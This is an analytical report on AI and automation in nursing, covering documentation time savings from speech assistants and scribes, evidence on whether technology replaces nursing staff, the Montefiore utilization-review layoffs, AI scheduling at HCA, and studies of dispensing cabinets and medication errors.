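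The study covered four kinds of charting: daily safety checks, fluid balance, vital signs and head-to-toe assessments. These are repetitive and have predictable fields, so they suit the software well. The largest reduction was 94%, for the safety checks. Nurses also chart many less predictable things, and they spend almost as long reading the record as writing in it.

Weirich is now chief nursing officer at Microsoft, which sells ambient documentation software for nurses. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The design was better than most in that Bon Secours expected all nurses to use the software with every patient, so the average doesn't come only from enthusiasts.

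### Fifteen minutes, measured with a stopwatch

The best direct measurement of nurses' time comes from German care homes. In *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026), observers followed 52 registered nurses through whole morning shifts before their employers introduced a speech assistant called voize, and again about eight weeks afterwards. Nurses dictate to voize on a smartphone, and it sorts what they say into draft entries for them to approve.

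Documentation took 54 minutes per shift before and 39 minutes after. Adjusted for differences between the nurses, the saving was 15 minutes, or 28%, with a margin of error from 8 to 22 minutes. About a quarter of the nurses saved more than 23 minutes, but another quarter saved less than three or lost time, and one took 33 minutes longer.

A 28% saving on the 117 minutes that nurses spent entering data in Sumner and colleagues' Singapore study would be about 33 minutes, so the 36.3 minutes from Bon Secours is possible. But hospital flowsheets differ from German care home records, and nobody has shown that the same percentage applies to hospitals.

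The nurses believed they had saved twice as much time. They estimated that documentation took 67 minutes before voize and 36 minutes after, a saving of 31 minutes. They may have counted tasks that the observers didn't, or remembered tedious work as taking longer than it did. A hospital that planned workloads around the nurses' estimates could assign them 16 minutes more work than they have time for.

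The study had no comparison group, so something else might have changed between the two observations. Schwabe and colleagues didn't record how many residents each nurse had on the days they watched. The company that makes voize employed the observers, but researchers from the Charité hospital in Berlin trained them, and the company didn't reward them for favourable results. The observers didn't consistently time how long nurses spent disinfecting their phones, so the true saving may be somewhat smaller.

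### Doctors' AI scribes

Research on doctors is much further along. Most of the evidence on AI scribes comes from appointments, where the software drafts a note from the conversation. Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco led a study that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,770 colleagues who didn't. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, and 13 fewer minutes in the record overall. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* explains that a "day" here means eight hours of scheduled patients.

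Total time in the record fell by less than documentation time did. Clinicians may have spent a few of the saved minutes on other tasks in the record, though the three-minute difference could also be chance. They used the record outside working hours about as much as their colleagues did.

The clinicians also saw about half an extra patient a week. Suppose a clinician has 40 scheduled patient-hours a week and each visit takes 30 minutes. She spends 67 fewer minutes in the record and uses 15 of them for the extra half-visit. The study doesn't establish how clinicians used the remaining 52 minutes.

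Clinicians who used the scribe for more than half of their visits cut their documentation time three times as much, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. Some clinicians may use it heavily because it works well for their kind of patient. If so, forcing the others to use it more wouldn't give them the same benefit. This possibility is also a problem for Weirich's view that leadership explains the gap between units.

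A randomized trial among outpatient clinicians found a similar effect. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day with no loss of note quality, and the clinicians were less exhausted, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the Mass General Brigham study, doubts that such modest time savings can fully explain reductions in burnout. Perhaps dictating is less tiring than typing. That would be a good reason to buy the software, but it wouldn't in itself free time for more patients.

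### The Wisconsin trial

The University of Wisconsin's *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time* may soon provide evidence from a randomized trial on whether AI note-taking software saves nurses time. The target enrollment is 250 registered nurses and nursing assistants. The trial has a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospital units start without the software and three groups of units begin using it in weeks 8, 11 and 14, in random order.

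Between weeks 8 and 14, researchers can compare units that have the software with units still waiting for it. A wave of influenza in week 10, for example, should make both groups busier, so the researchers won't mistake it for an effect of the software. The German study lacked this protection. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, the university has already used a stepped-wedge design to test AI scribes with 66 practitioners. That trial randomized individuals, but randomizing whole units makes more sense for nurses because they share patients and learn from each other.

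The University of Wisconsin began the trial on 5 May 2026 and lists December 2026 as its completion date. No results had appeared by early December.

The trial's results, when they come, won't show whether any time savings persist, because all units will have the software after week 14, leaving only six weeks to compare units with and without it. The trial also focuses on time spent in flowsheets and on staff wellbeing. If researchers looked only at flowsheet time, a nurse who narrated an assessment for three minutes to avoid two minutes of typing would appear to save time.

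### Correcting the drafts

Clinicians have to check what the software writes. At Advocate Health, a large health system based in North Carolina, nurses review and edit every draft, according to AONL's *Advocate Health offers tips to make nurses want to use ambient AI*. A study of 14 emergency departments, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, describes reviewing, editing and legally signing drafts as a new responsibility for clinicians. It also found that clinicians finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted, which gets information to colleagues sooner but doesn't mean 3.4 hours less work.

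Nurses in the German care homes spent more time reviewing entries (1.5 minutes a shift, up from 0.8) and looking up information (4.8 minutes, up from 3.5). Observers may have counted some corrections as ordinary documentation, but the 15-minute saving covers all documentation tasks, so it already accounts for the time nurses actually spent checking.

The nurses may not have checked their notes enough. After the change, they rated their documentation as less complete and of lower quality, although these declines could be due to chance. Schwabe and colleagues didn't audit the charts, so we don't know whether more errors got through. Omissions are particularly hard to catch because a nurse has to remember what she said to notice that something is missing.

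Carefully checking AI-drafted chart entries can use up most of the time they save. Suppose a nurse makes 150 entries a shift and takes 15 seconds to type each one, or 37.5 minutes in all. If she can check a draft in five seconds, checking takes 12.5 minutes and she saves 25, ignoring the time she spends speaking. If she goes back to the monitor or the patient when she is unsure, and checking averages 12 seconds an entry, she saves only 7.5 minutes. She saves the most time by approving every draft unread, so careless approval will look like the best result unless researchers also check the charts for errors.

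The history of electronic records suggests that new documentation requirements could also reduce the time saved. Managers have less reason to refuse requests for new fields once nurses can fill them in by talking. If the hospital added 100 entries a shift and each took five seconds to check, the nurse who had saved 25 minutes would have less than 17 left.

### Can nurses use the saved minutes?

Fifteen minutes saved over a shift may not come as a single block. If the software takes 20 seconds off each of 45 entries, each gap is too short to teach a patient to inject insulin, and a manager can't add up such gaps across several nurses and count the total as one nurse's spare time. The nurse could use some of them to look at the patient instead of the screen, and might then notice that the patient is getting worse.

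Nurses who leave their charting until the end of the shift get any time saved in a single block. Fierce Healthcare's *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will* describes a nurse at Atrium Health Union in North Carolina who spoke her assessments aloud as she made them and went home on time, while her colleagues stayed to type. The article comes from people who promote the technology, and it covers only one nurse on one shift. Time saved at the end of a shift is likely to benefit the nurse, who goes home earlier, and the hospital, which may pay less overtime. Patients already have another nurse by then, so they gain mainly from a more up-to-date chart.

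Some of the benefit won't shorten nurses' work, because they often do two things at once, as those in Singapore did. If software takes over the typing a nurse does while talking to a patient, the conversation lasts just as long, but the patient has her full attention. To find out how much this happens, observers would have to follow nurses for whole shifts, as they did in Germany, and time the care as well as the charting.

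## Do employers use technology to cut nursing posts?

When software saves nurses an hour, their employer can let them keep that time or pay for one hour less of nursing. Economists call the second choice substitution, because technology replaces some nursing hours. In the opposite case, complementarity, technology makes each nursing hour more valuable, so the employer buys as many hours as before, or more.

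Most of the evidence on whether employers use technology to cut nursing posts predates current AI tools. It comes from nursing homes and hospitals that adopted electronic ordering, electronic records and robots. The evidence on AI itself is mostly news about individual employers.

### Electronic ordering in nursing homes

When a nursing home doctor writes a prescription on paper, a nurse copies it into the home's own system, often checks it with the doctor, and orders the medicine from a pharmacy. With electronic ordering, the doctor types the prescription, and the computer sends it to the pharmacy and updates the resident's record. In *Does Technology Substitute for Nurses?*, Lu, Rui and Seidmann followed 2,119 American nursing homes from 2006 to 2012. The share with electronic ordering rose from 9.4% in 2005 to 31.8% in 2011.

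The researchers compared each home's staffing before and after it adopted the technology, allowing for national changes from year to year and for trends in each state. Across all the homes, adoption had no effect on staffing. But licensed-nurse time per resident (registered and practical nurses together) fell by 5.8% in high-end homes and rose by 7.6% in low-end ones. High-end homes were those whose staffing in 2005 exceeded their state's legal minimum by more than the median home's did. If a home gave each resident an hour of licensed nursing a day, these changes would mean about three and a half minutes less in a high-end home and four and a half minutes more in a low-end one.

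Lu and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each home chooses the number of nurses that leaves it with the most money after paying them:

surplus per resident = revenue per resident − wage × nurses per resident

In the model, the quality of care is the number of nurses per resident multiplied by the level of automation. Nurses and technology are therefore complements, because better technology increases how much each additional nurse adds to quality. Higher quality raises revenue by attracting residents who pay more. In 2015, one large chain received about $500 a day for a resident covered by Medicare and less than $194 for one covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

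Revenue can't keep rising at the same rate, though, because a home can do no better than fill every bed with the best-paying residents. A home close to that point gains little from improving its care, while another nurse costs as much as the last one did. Such a home profits more from substitution, employing fewer nurses and letting the technology raise quality slightly. A low-end home can still gain a lot of revenue by improving its care, so it hires more nurses.

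Under the researchers' revenue formula, better technology leads a home to hire more nurses if its first dollar of spending on nurses would bring in less than about $2.72, and to cut nurses if it would bring in more. For example, if automation improves by 10%, a home whose first dollar brings in $2 would employ 3.4% more nurses, and a home whose first dollar brings in $5 would employ 3.7% fewer. The exact threshold depends on the formula, which the researchers chose partly because it is easy to work with, but they say other formulas give the same pattern.

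The model fits the results, but other explanations could account for some of them. Low-end homes were close to the legal minimum, so they had little room to cut staff. That would explain why their staffing didn't fall, but not why it rose. Homes with unusually high or low staffing in 2005 might also have moved back towards the average in later years, with or without new software. Homes also didn't adopt the technology at random. For example, a new owner might buy software and hire nurses at the same time.

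After nursing homes adopted electronic ordering, their ratings for clinical quality rose by an average of 6.9%, but they admitted 14.7% fewer Medicaid residents, while total admissions stayed the same. Both high-end and low-end homes showed this pattern. They seem to have used better care partly to attract people who paid more, so poorer residents may have had more trouble getting a place, even where nursing jobs increased.

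If the model is right, technology adds nursing jobs only where someone pays for better nursing. A hospital that gets paid the same regardless of the quality of its nursing has less reason to hire, unless better nursing saves it money by shortening stays or preventing complications.

### Electronic records in a state with a staffing law

Furukawa, Raghu and Shao (2010) found no sign that electronic records reduced demand for nurses on ordinary medical and surgical wards at 326 Californian hospitals from 1998 to 2007, although they had expected a reduction. In what they defined as the second stage of adoption, registered-nurse hours per patient day were 15% to 26% higher. Costs per discharge also rose by 6% to 10%.

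But California's limits on patients per nurse took effect in 2004, during the study. According to Cook and colleagues' figures, the hospitals with the fewest nurses before the law had to provide 50% more nursing time per patient afterwards and the next group 27% more, while the best-staffed hospitals had to provide no more. If the hospitals that needed to hire were also installing electronic records around that time, the law could account for the whole increase in the study. Furukawa and colleagues compared each hospital with itself, but that doesn't rule out the law's effect, because it forced some hospitals to change much more than others.

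The law also stopped hospitals from going below the minimum. A hospital whose software let four nurses do the work of five might still have had to employ the fifth. The study is therefore weak evidence about what hospitals would do if they were free to cut.

Even without the law, more nursing hours wouldn't necessarily mean the records made nurses more valuable. Charting often took longer after hospitals switched to electronic records, and a hospital might have hired nurses just to keep up with it. Employment figures alone don't show whether a tool makes nurses more useful or wastes their time.

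### Care robots in Japan

Japan's government defines a robot as a device that senses information, makes a decision based on it and takes a physical action. Care homes use transfer robots, some of them worn by staff, to help lift residents from bed to wheelchair. Mobility robots help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet. Monitoring robots are mainly sensors that alert staff when someone has left their bed or fallen.

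Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed Japanese nursing homes in 2020 and again in 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), which was published in a journal in January 2025. Homes with more robots employed more people and kept them longer. The differences were small, according to their summary for the Cato Institute. A 10% increase in robots was associated with 0.24% more staff. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3% more caregivers, or about 1.2 people.

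Homes with more monitoring and transfer robots also had more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists, so the extra 1.2 staff don't necessarily mean more care for each resident. If the number of residents also grew by 3%, each would have the same share of caregivers' time as before, plus help from the robots.

Care seems to have improved in some ways. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. Better-staffed wards tend to detect more ulcers, so a decline in recorded cases is more convincing when staffing has risen than when it has fallen. But mobility robots were associated with more falls. The researchers suggest that frail residents can be at risk when they use new technology to move around more. A home might reasonably accept some additional falls so that residents can be more independent, but it needs staff nearby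 when they happen.

The other study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), was published in a journal in August 2026 but uses a 2017 survey of about 860 homes. It was designed to test whether robots affect staffing. A growing or well-run home may both buy robots and hire people, so simply comparing homes with and without robots could be misleading. From 2015, though, some of Japan's prefectures (its regional governments) paid part of the cost of a robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), while others paid nothing. A home's location therefore affected whether it bought robots but shouldn't have affected its staffing in any other way. If homes in prefectures with subsidies had more staff, the robots would be the likely reason. Economists call this the instrumental variable method.

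Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* reports that, by this method, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and total staff by about 26%. Homes also had less difficulty keeping staff. All of the growth was in nonregular jobs, which are flexible and often part-time, and usually come with fewer benefits.

An increase of 26% seems too large for devices that qualified for a subsidy of no more than $1,000 each. One study examines the effect of having more robots and the other the effect of having any, but the gap between their results is still very wide. Prefectures paid the subsidies from a fund that they could also spend on other improvements to long-term care, so a prefecture keen on robots might also have helped its homes to recruit in other ways. Eggleston and colleagues found that prefectures with and without subsidies had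 been similar beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Robots probably increased employment, but by much less than a quarter.

If the figures count people, the increase in working time would be smaller still. For example, if a home with 40 full-time staff hires ten half-time workers, it has 25% more staff but only 12.5% more hours of care.

There is less evidence on wages. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% above the average minimum wage. The government sets the prices that homes charge, so a home can't raise them to pay its staff more. The 2021 version of the Eggleston paper found that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly wages, which the researchers thought was consistent with a lighter burden of care. The abstract of the 2026 version doesn't mention wages.

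Japanese care homes had little opportunity to use robots to cut jobs. The ratio of job offers to applicants in care work is about twice the national average, the government requires minimum staffing, and the homes in the 2017 survey are all nonprofits. A home with posts it can't fill has no reason to abolish them, and a machine that reduces back strain may help it fill them. The Japanese results therefore support the optimists where carers are scarce. They are much weaker evidence about employers that could hire nurses but would rather not pay for them.

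### Twelve posts at Montefiore

The best-documented case of a hospital cutting nursing posts after bringing in new software is at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. The hospital had 12 nurses in utilization review, the work of persuading insurers to pay for care. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), these nurses examined records and treatment plans, prepared the medical case for treatment, answered insurers' questions and appealed refusals to pay.

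Nurses at Montefiore went on strike on 12 January 2026 and ratified a new contract on 11 February. When the 12 nurses came back, they had to use a tool from Datavant, a health data company, to send patients' information to insurers. The news outlet Prism reports that they assumed the tool was for clearing the backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal.

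On 6 May, a union representative told the nurses that the hospital planned to cut their posts. Letters dated 28 May gave them 45 days' notice, and the posts ended on 12 July. One of the 12 nurses, Marilyn Shuler, had worked at Montefiore for 39 years. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), she asked the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review" and to use AI to support nurses. The contract allows the nurses to claim other jobs at the hospital by seniority, but some are retiring instead, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026).

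Under the contract the nurses had just won, if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, Montefiore has to meet the union to "avoid those impacts" (Hughes, 2026, *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*). The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, because the hospital had sent the layoff notices without holding that meeting. It has since filed a second because nurses suspect that managers are doing work the contract reserves for union members. As of early December, there were no reports of a ruling on either.

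Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the tool as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Ajita Mathew, another Montefiore nurse, told the paper that management had said Datavant wasn't AI. She said managers had told nurses that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the insurer, but hadn't made clear whether that meant a nurse or a machine. Datavant's website describes it as an AI platform. According to Hughes, Montefiore's executives now say they don't know exactly which technology the company uses.

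That ignorance may help the hospital, because the clause applies only if AI causes the loss of staff. Montefiore can argue that the tool isn't AI, or that the posts disappeared because it hired a contractor. Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian might find it even harder to prove a breach. Their clause applies only if AI "directly causes" the loss, and then requires the two sides to "meet and discuss, in good faith", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which accuses the union of selling out its members. If the Montefiore nurses win the first grievance, the clause itself entitles them to a meeting about their jobs but doesn't guarantee that they will be reinstated. A clause that covered any nursing post lost to new technology or to a contractor would at least avoid the argument about what counts as AI.

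The case shows that a hospital may cut nursing posts soon after introducing software that does part of the work, even when a strike over AI has just ended. It is unclear how much of the work the software took over. If the nurses are right about the managers, some of it went to other people.

However, utilization review nurses work on records and with insurers, not at the bedside, so removing them doesn't change how many patients each ward nurse has. The research that links understaffed wards to deaths therefore doesn't apply. Patients could still come to harm if an insurer refuses to authorize an operation and nobody at the hospital makes a good case for it. Shuler said most of her cases were complex and didn't "fit a template". Montefiore has a financial reason to do these reviews well, since it loses money when an insurer refuses to pay for care it has already given. Its denial rate and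 the share of appeals it wins, before and after July, would be better evidence than either side's statements.

Mercy Health's medical centre in Springfield, Ohio, is replacing dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors and alert nurses to emergencies. New technology will send the data directly to the staff caring for the patients, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*. The technicians aren't nurses, so replacing them wouldn't show up in a count of nursing posts. But if the system sends nurses more false alarms than the technicians did, each nurse will have more work and less time for patients.

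### Timpani

Scheduling software can affect nursing hours without any layoffs. HCA Healthcare built a program called Timpani with the data analytics company Palantir. It uses forecasts of patient numbers to draft schedules, which managers then review. Timpani cut the time needed to make a schedule from 10–20 hours a month to one hour, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*. HCA says managers now have more time to support their nurses.

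HCA also says that nurses helped to create Timpani and that it "does not independently make scheduling decisions", according to the North Carolina news site Cardinal & Pine. The software supplier MEDITECH reported early on that the nine hospitals then using the program had honoured 98% of nurses' requests not to work a particular shift.

Nurses at several HCA hospitals, however, have complained that the scheduling tool Timpani ignores their shift preferences, and have raised concerns about staffing (Twenter, 2026, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*). AFSC (2026), a Quaker organization that wants hospitals to drop Palantir, says that nurses find the schedules faulty and unsustainable. In Wells and Park's composite story, Susan spends a week looking for someone who could override the scheduling system, then works a night she had asked to have off.

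Both sides could be right. Suppose a nurse asks for four shifts off each month and the hospital grants 98% of such requests. If refusals fall at random, she has a 62% chance of at least one refusal in a year, so most nurses would have had a request refused. Time off is also only one kind of preference. A nurse could get every day off she asked for and still have a tiring mix of day and night shifts. A manager may have the authority to change the schedule but have nobody to replace Susan.

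The effect of forecasting on nursing hours depends on how the hospital staffed its wards before. Suppose a ward needs five nurses on a third of days, six on another third and seven on the rest, but nobody knows in advance which days are which. A cautious manager schedules seven every day. With a perfect forecast, she could schedule an average of six, cutting nursing hours by one-seventh without ever being short. At another hospital, the manager of a similar ward has always scheduled six. A perfect forecast wouldn't change her total hours, but her ward would no longer be a nurse short on a third of days. Her patients would benefit, since the evidence of danger is strongest for unexpected shortages. The first ward would lose the spare nurses who could cover when a forecast was wrong, as real forecasts sometimes are.

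HCA's published figures cover managers' time and nurses' requests. To find out whether Timpani reduces nurse staffing, researchers would need to compare nursing hours per patient before and after each hospital adopted it, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

It would also help to know how well managers understand what they are reviewing. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for German hospitals that forecasts a ward's care needs over the next 30 days and suggests schedule changes, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift looks overstaffed. Nurses and planners who tried it often misinterpreted the range of uncertainty around a forecast, and seeing the range made them less confident in their decisions. A manager who misreads that range may send home a nurse the ward turns out to need.

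### Removing one nurse from a ward

The German prototype converts minutes of care into a number of nurses by dividing by 480, the number of minutes in an eight-hour shift. A hospital could use the same method to convert the time AI saves into a number of posts.

Suppose six nurses care for 30 patients on a twelve-hour shift. Each patient gets 144 minutes of nursing time, including paperwork. Suppose AI note-taking then saves each nurse 36.3 minutes, which is what Bon Secours calculated nurses would save if every unit did as well as its best ones. Each nurse can now do what used to take 756.3 minutes, so each patient gets the equivalent of about 151 minutes. If the hospital removes one nurse, each patient gets the equivalent of about 126 minutes.

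| Minutes AI saves each nurse | Minutes per patient, six nurses | Minutes per patient, five nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 120 |
| 15 (measured in German care homes) | 147 | 122.5 |
| 36.3 (calculated by Bon Secours) | 151 | 126 |
| 144 | 173 | 144 |

To make up for the missing nurse's 720-minute shift, the software would have to save each of the five remaining nurses 144 minutes. If they spent as long entering data as the nurses in Singapore, the software would save slightly less than that, even if it did all the data entry and nobody had to check its work.

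A large hospital could make a smaller cut. Twenty nurses who each save 36.3 minutes free up 726 minutes, just over one shift. A hospital with 21 nurses on duty could therefore remove one and give patients as much nursing time as before, with each remaining nurse caring for 5.25 patients instead of 5. If each nurse saved the 15 minutes that researchers measured in Germany, the hospital could remove one nurse in 49. Removing one in six, as in the example, would take away far more nursing time than the software saves.

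Above all, these calculations assume that all minutes are interchangeable. Many of the saved minutes may come in gaps too short to use. Five nurses can't be in six rooms when several patients get worse at once, however quickly they chart, and it often takes two people to turn a heavy patient. These are reasons to think that losing a nurse would do more harm than the table suggests, though it would matter less during any quiet periods on the ward.

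The example also assumes that each nurse still saves 36.3 minutes when she has six patients instead of five. If the saving grew along with her charting, each patient would get about 127 minutes instead of 126. The example also assumes that the hospital is legally allowed to make the cut. In California it wouldn't be, because five nurses for 30 patients would break the legal limit on an ordinary ward.

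Elsewhere, the decision may depend on money. At the average wage for 2022, a registered nurse costs about $465 for a twelve-hour shift, before benefits, or $15.50 for each of the 30 patients. Keeping the sixth nurse gives each patient about 25 more minutes of nursing. The hospital benefits financially if those minutes are worth more than $15.50 per patient, for instance because a few patients recover sooner and free their beds. But the ward's monthly budget includes the nurse's wage and has no entry for the cost of complications that a sixth nurse would have prevented.

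## Did automated dispensing and barcode scanning reduce errors and work?

Giving medicines is a nurse's largest hands-on task, and hospitals have been automating parts of it since the 1980s. Doctors now type their orders into a computer. Nurses take drugs from an automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled cupboard on the ward that releases medicines to an identified nurse. They then scan barcodes before giving a dose. None of this requires machine learning, but hospitals bought it for much the same reasons they now buy AI care assistants, to prevent mistakes and save time. Researchers have had decades to check whether it does.

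### One dose from order to patient

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to have an antibiotic at 2 p.m. In a hospital with all three technologies, this is what typically happens:

1. The doctor picks the drug, dose and time on a screen. Nobody has to read handwriting or copy the order, and the software may warn about an unusually large dose.
2. A pharmacist reviews the order. The drug then appears under the patient's name at the cabinet.
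3. The nurse logs in and selects the patient and the drug, and the cabinet unlocks the right drawer.
4. At the bedside, the nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the order. This is barcode medication administration.
5. If they match, the nurse gives the drug and the computer records the dose. If they don't, the nurse gets an alert.

An override means taking a drug from a cabinet without the usual check, or proceeding despite a warning. Hospitals need overrides because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait for a pharmacist.

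The cabinet and the scanner rely on the doctor's order. If the doctor ordered the wrong antibiotic, the cabinet will release it and the scanner will confirm it. Neither device can detect a nurse injecting the drug too fast.

### Electronic ordering at children's hospitals

Electronic ordering had mixed effects on staffing in nursing homes. Hospital researchers have mostly studied whether it protects patients. The most alarming result came from a children's hospital that introduced it throughout the building in six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) set out to show that it saved lives. They studied 1,942 children sent there by other hospitals for specialized care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate.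 After adjustment for other influences on survival, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high, with a margin of error from 1.94 to 5.55.

Doctors needed more time to enter an order than to write one by hand, as Han and colleagues also found. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, add that medicines were now kept in the hospital pharmacy instead of at the bedside, so doses arrived later. A few minutes matter a great deal to a child in shock. If these delays caused the deaths, the reorganization around the software did at least as much harm as the software itself. Seasonal illness may also explain part of the rise in deaths, since the five-month period did not cover a full year.

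A second hospital installed the same system after its leaders talked to those at the first. It prepared standard sets of orders to save typing, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and urged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in the children's intensive care unit there over the next 13 months. *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, 2010) reported that deaths at a third hospital fell by 20% over 18 months, although other improvements there may have contributed.

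The three studies followed different groups of children and compared each hospital with its own past, so we can't determine from them how many deaths electronic ordering prevents or causes. But the first two hospitals had different results with the same software, which is a good reason to think that the way a hospital introduces a system affects whether patients live.

A system can reduce errors without reducing injuries. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarizes a study of electronic ordering for children in hospital. Fewer serious errors reached patients, but drugs injured as many children as before. Dosing errors, the most common kind, didn't decrease, although the system had features designed to prevent them.

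### Errors at the cabinet

The best test of dispensing cabinets took place in two intensive care units at a large French hospital. Chapuis and colleagues (2010), in *Automated drug dispensing system reduces medication errors in an intensive care setting*, chose one unit at random to get a cabinet and observed 1,476 medicines as nurses picked, prepared and gave them. Errors fell from 20.4% of opportunities to 13.5% in the unit with the cabinet, and from 19.3% to 18.6% in the other. Allowing for the fall in the second unit, the cabinet prevented about six errors in every 100 opportunities, mostly in preparing drugs.

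The dispensing cabinets did not measurably reduce the errors that harmed patients. Most errors in both units were harmless, so the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Tu, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units*, offer another explanation. The dangerous errors were mostly ones such as infusing a drug at the wrong rate or by the wrong route, which happen after the drug has left the cabinet.

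Tu and colleagues studied seven automated dispensing cabinets in intensive care units with 116 beds in Taiwan. Over six months, dispensing errors fell from eight to zero. Nurses' errors in preparing and giving medicines rose from 17 to 22, which could be due to chance. The cabinets held only 253 of the 760 drugs that doctors prescribed there. Nurses' errors with those 253 drugs fell from nine to five, but that could also be due to chance.

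The Taiwanese and French figures differ enormously because the French team watched nurses at work, whereas the Taiwanese team counted errors that staff had reported. The Taiwanese units dispensed about 207,000 items in the first six months, so 17 nursing errors would be fewer than one in 12,000. The French observers saw errors in roughly one of every five opportunities. Different definitions of an error can't explain a gap that large. Staff reports probably miss nearly all errors, and a change in the number of reports may only reflect how willing staff are to report.

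A study of a Korean emergency department also relied on reported errors, but it compared drugs kept in an automated cabinet with other drugs. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Hospital Information System-Integrated Automated Dispensing Cabinet on Medication Use*, found that reported errors fell from 41 in the six months before the department began using the cabinet to 14 in the six months after. The second period included the start of the Covid pandemic, which might have changed both the work and the reporting. But errors with drugs in the cabinet fell from 13 to two, while errors with other drugs only fell from 11 to ten. If staff had simply reported less, both should have fallen sharply. The rest of the improvement was in delivery errors, which fell from 17 to two. None of the 55 errors harmed a patient, so the study can't show that the cabinet prevented harm.

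Cabinets can also cause mistakes. *Implementation of an Automated Dispensing Cabinet System* (Wang, Tsan and Chen, 2021) covers 24 months on Taiwanese wards, where some drawers held two to four kinds of bottled medicine and nurses sometimes took the wrong one. The screen might show "2 bottles per day" above an instruction to take out one bottle, so a nurse who read only the first line could give a double dose. Reported errors still fell from 12 in the year before the cabinets to 8 in the year after, though this again may have been chance.

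### Whose time did cabinets save?

Nurses on those wards spent more time preparing medicines after the cabinets arrived. Before the change, pharmacy staff packed a box with each patient's drugs for the day, and the nurse took it from a cart. Afterwards, the nurse collected most drugs from the cabinet and checked them there. The wards had no barcode scanners, so the nurse repeated all the checks when sorting the drugs for each patient.

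| Unit | Minutes to prepare one patient's medicines, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| C | 1.2 | 2.4 |

For a nurse with five patients, that is six to 12 more minutes each time she prepares everyone's medicines. But urgent drugs, which used to take 10 to 15 minutes to arrive from the pharmacy, were usually available from the cabinet within three. Most of the nurses liked the cabinets, perhaps because they no longer had to wait for the pharmacy.

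*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 papers on dispensing cabinets and found similar transfers of work elsewhere. In an American study from 1996, pharmacists gained time for clinical work, but nurses on two units spent the same share of their time on medicines as before. At a Brazilian hospital, nurses spent six fewer hours a day counting stock, but pharmacy assistants spent four more hours refilling the cabinets and managing stock, so the hospital saved two hours a day overall.

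In other studies, nurses saved time on some tasks. At a British mental health hospital, the average time to give a dose fell from 2.94 minutes to 2.37, which saved each ward about 66 minutes a day. In an Australian emergency department, nurses got controlled drugs such as opioids faster because the cabinet kept the register that they had previously filled in by hand. But unscheduled drugs took longer because nurses now had to log in and enter the patient's details.

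These results make sense given what each cabinet replaced. Nurses save time if they used to search several cupboards or fill in a paper register, and lose time if a pharmacist used to sort the drugs for them. A hospital can't predict its own time savings from another hospital's without knowing how both handled drugs before.

A study at a Finnish hospital provides rare evidence of how nurses used the time they saved. The hospital built automated dispensing cabinets into the walls of its new operating theatres, so that staff could fill them from outside and nurses could open them from inside. Metsämuuronen, Kokki and colleagues (2020), in *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, found that the time theatre nurses spent finding and preparing drugs fell from 55 minutes per eight-hour shift to 23. The time they spent looking after the patient during operations rose by 29 minutes,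 so nearly all of the time saved went to patient care. Nurses left the theatre to fetch something in seven of 11 operations before the change and in one of eight after it. A nurse who stays in the theatre is still with the same patient, so the hospital couldn't easily use the saved minutes for anything else.

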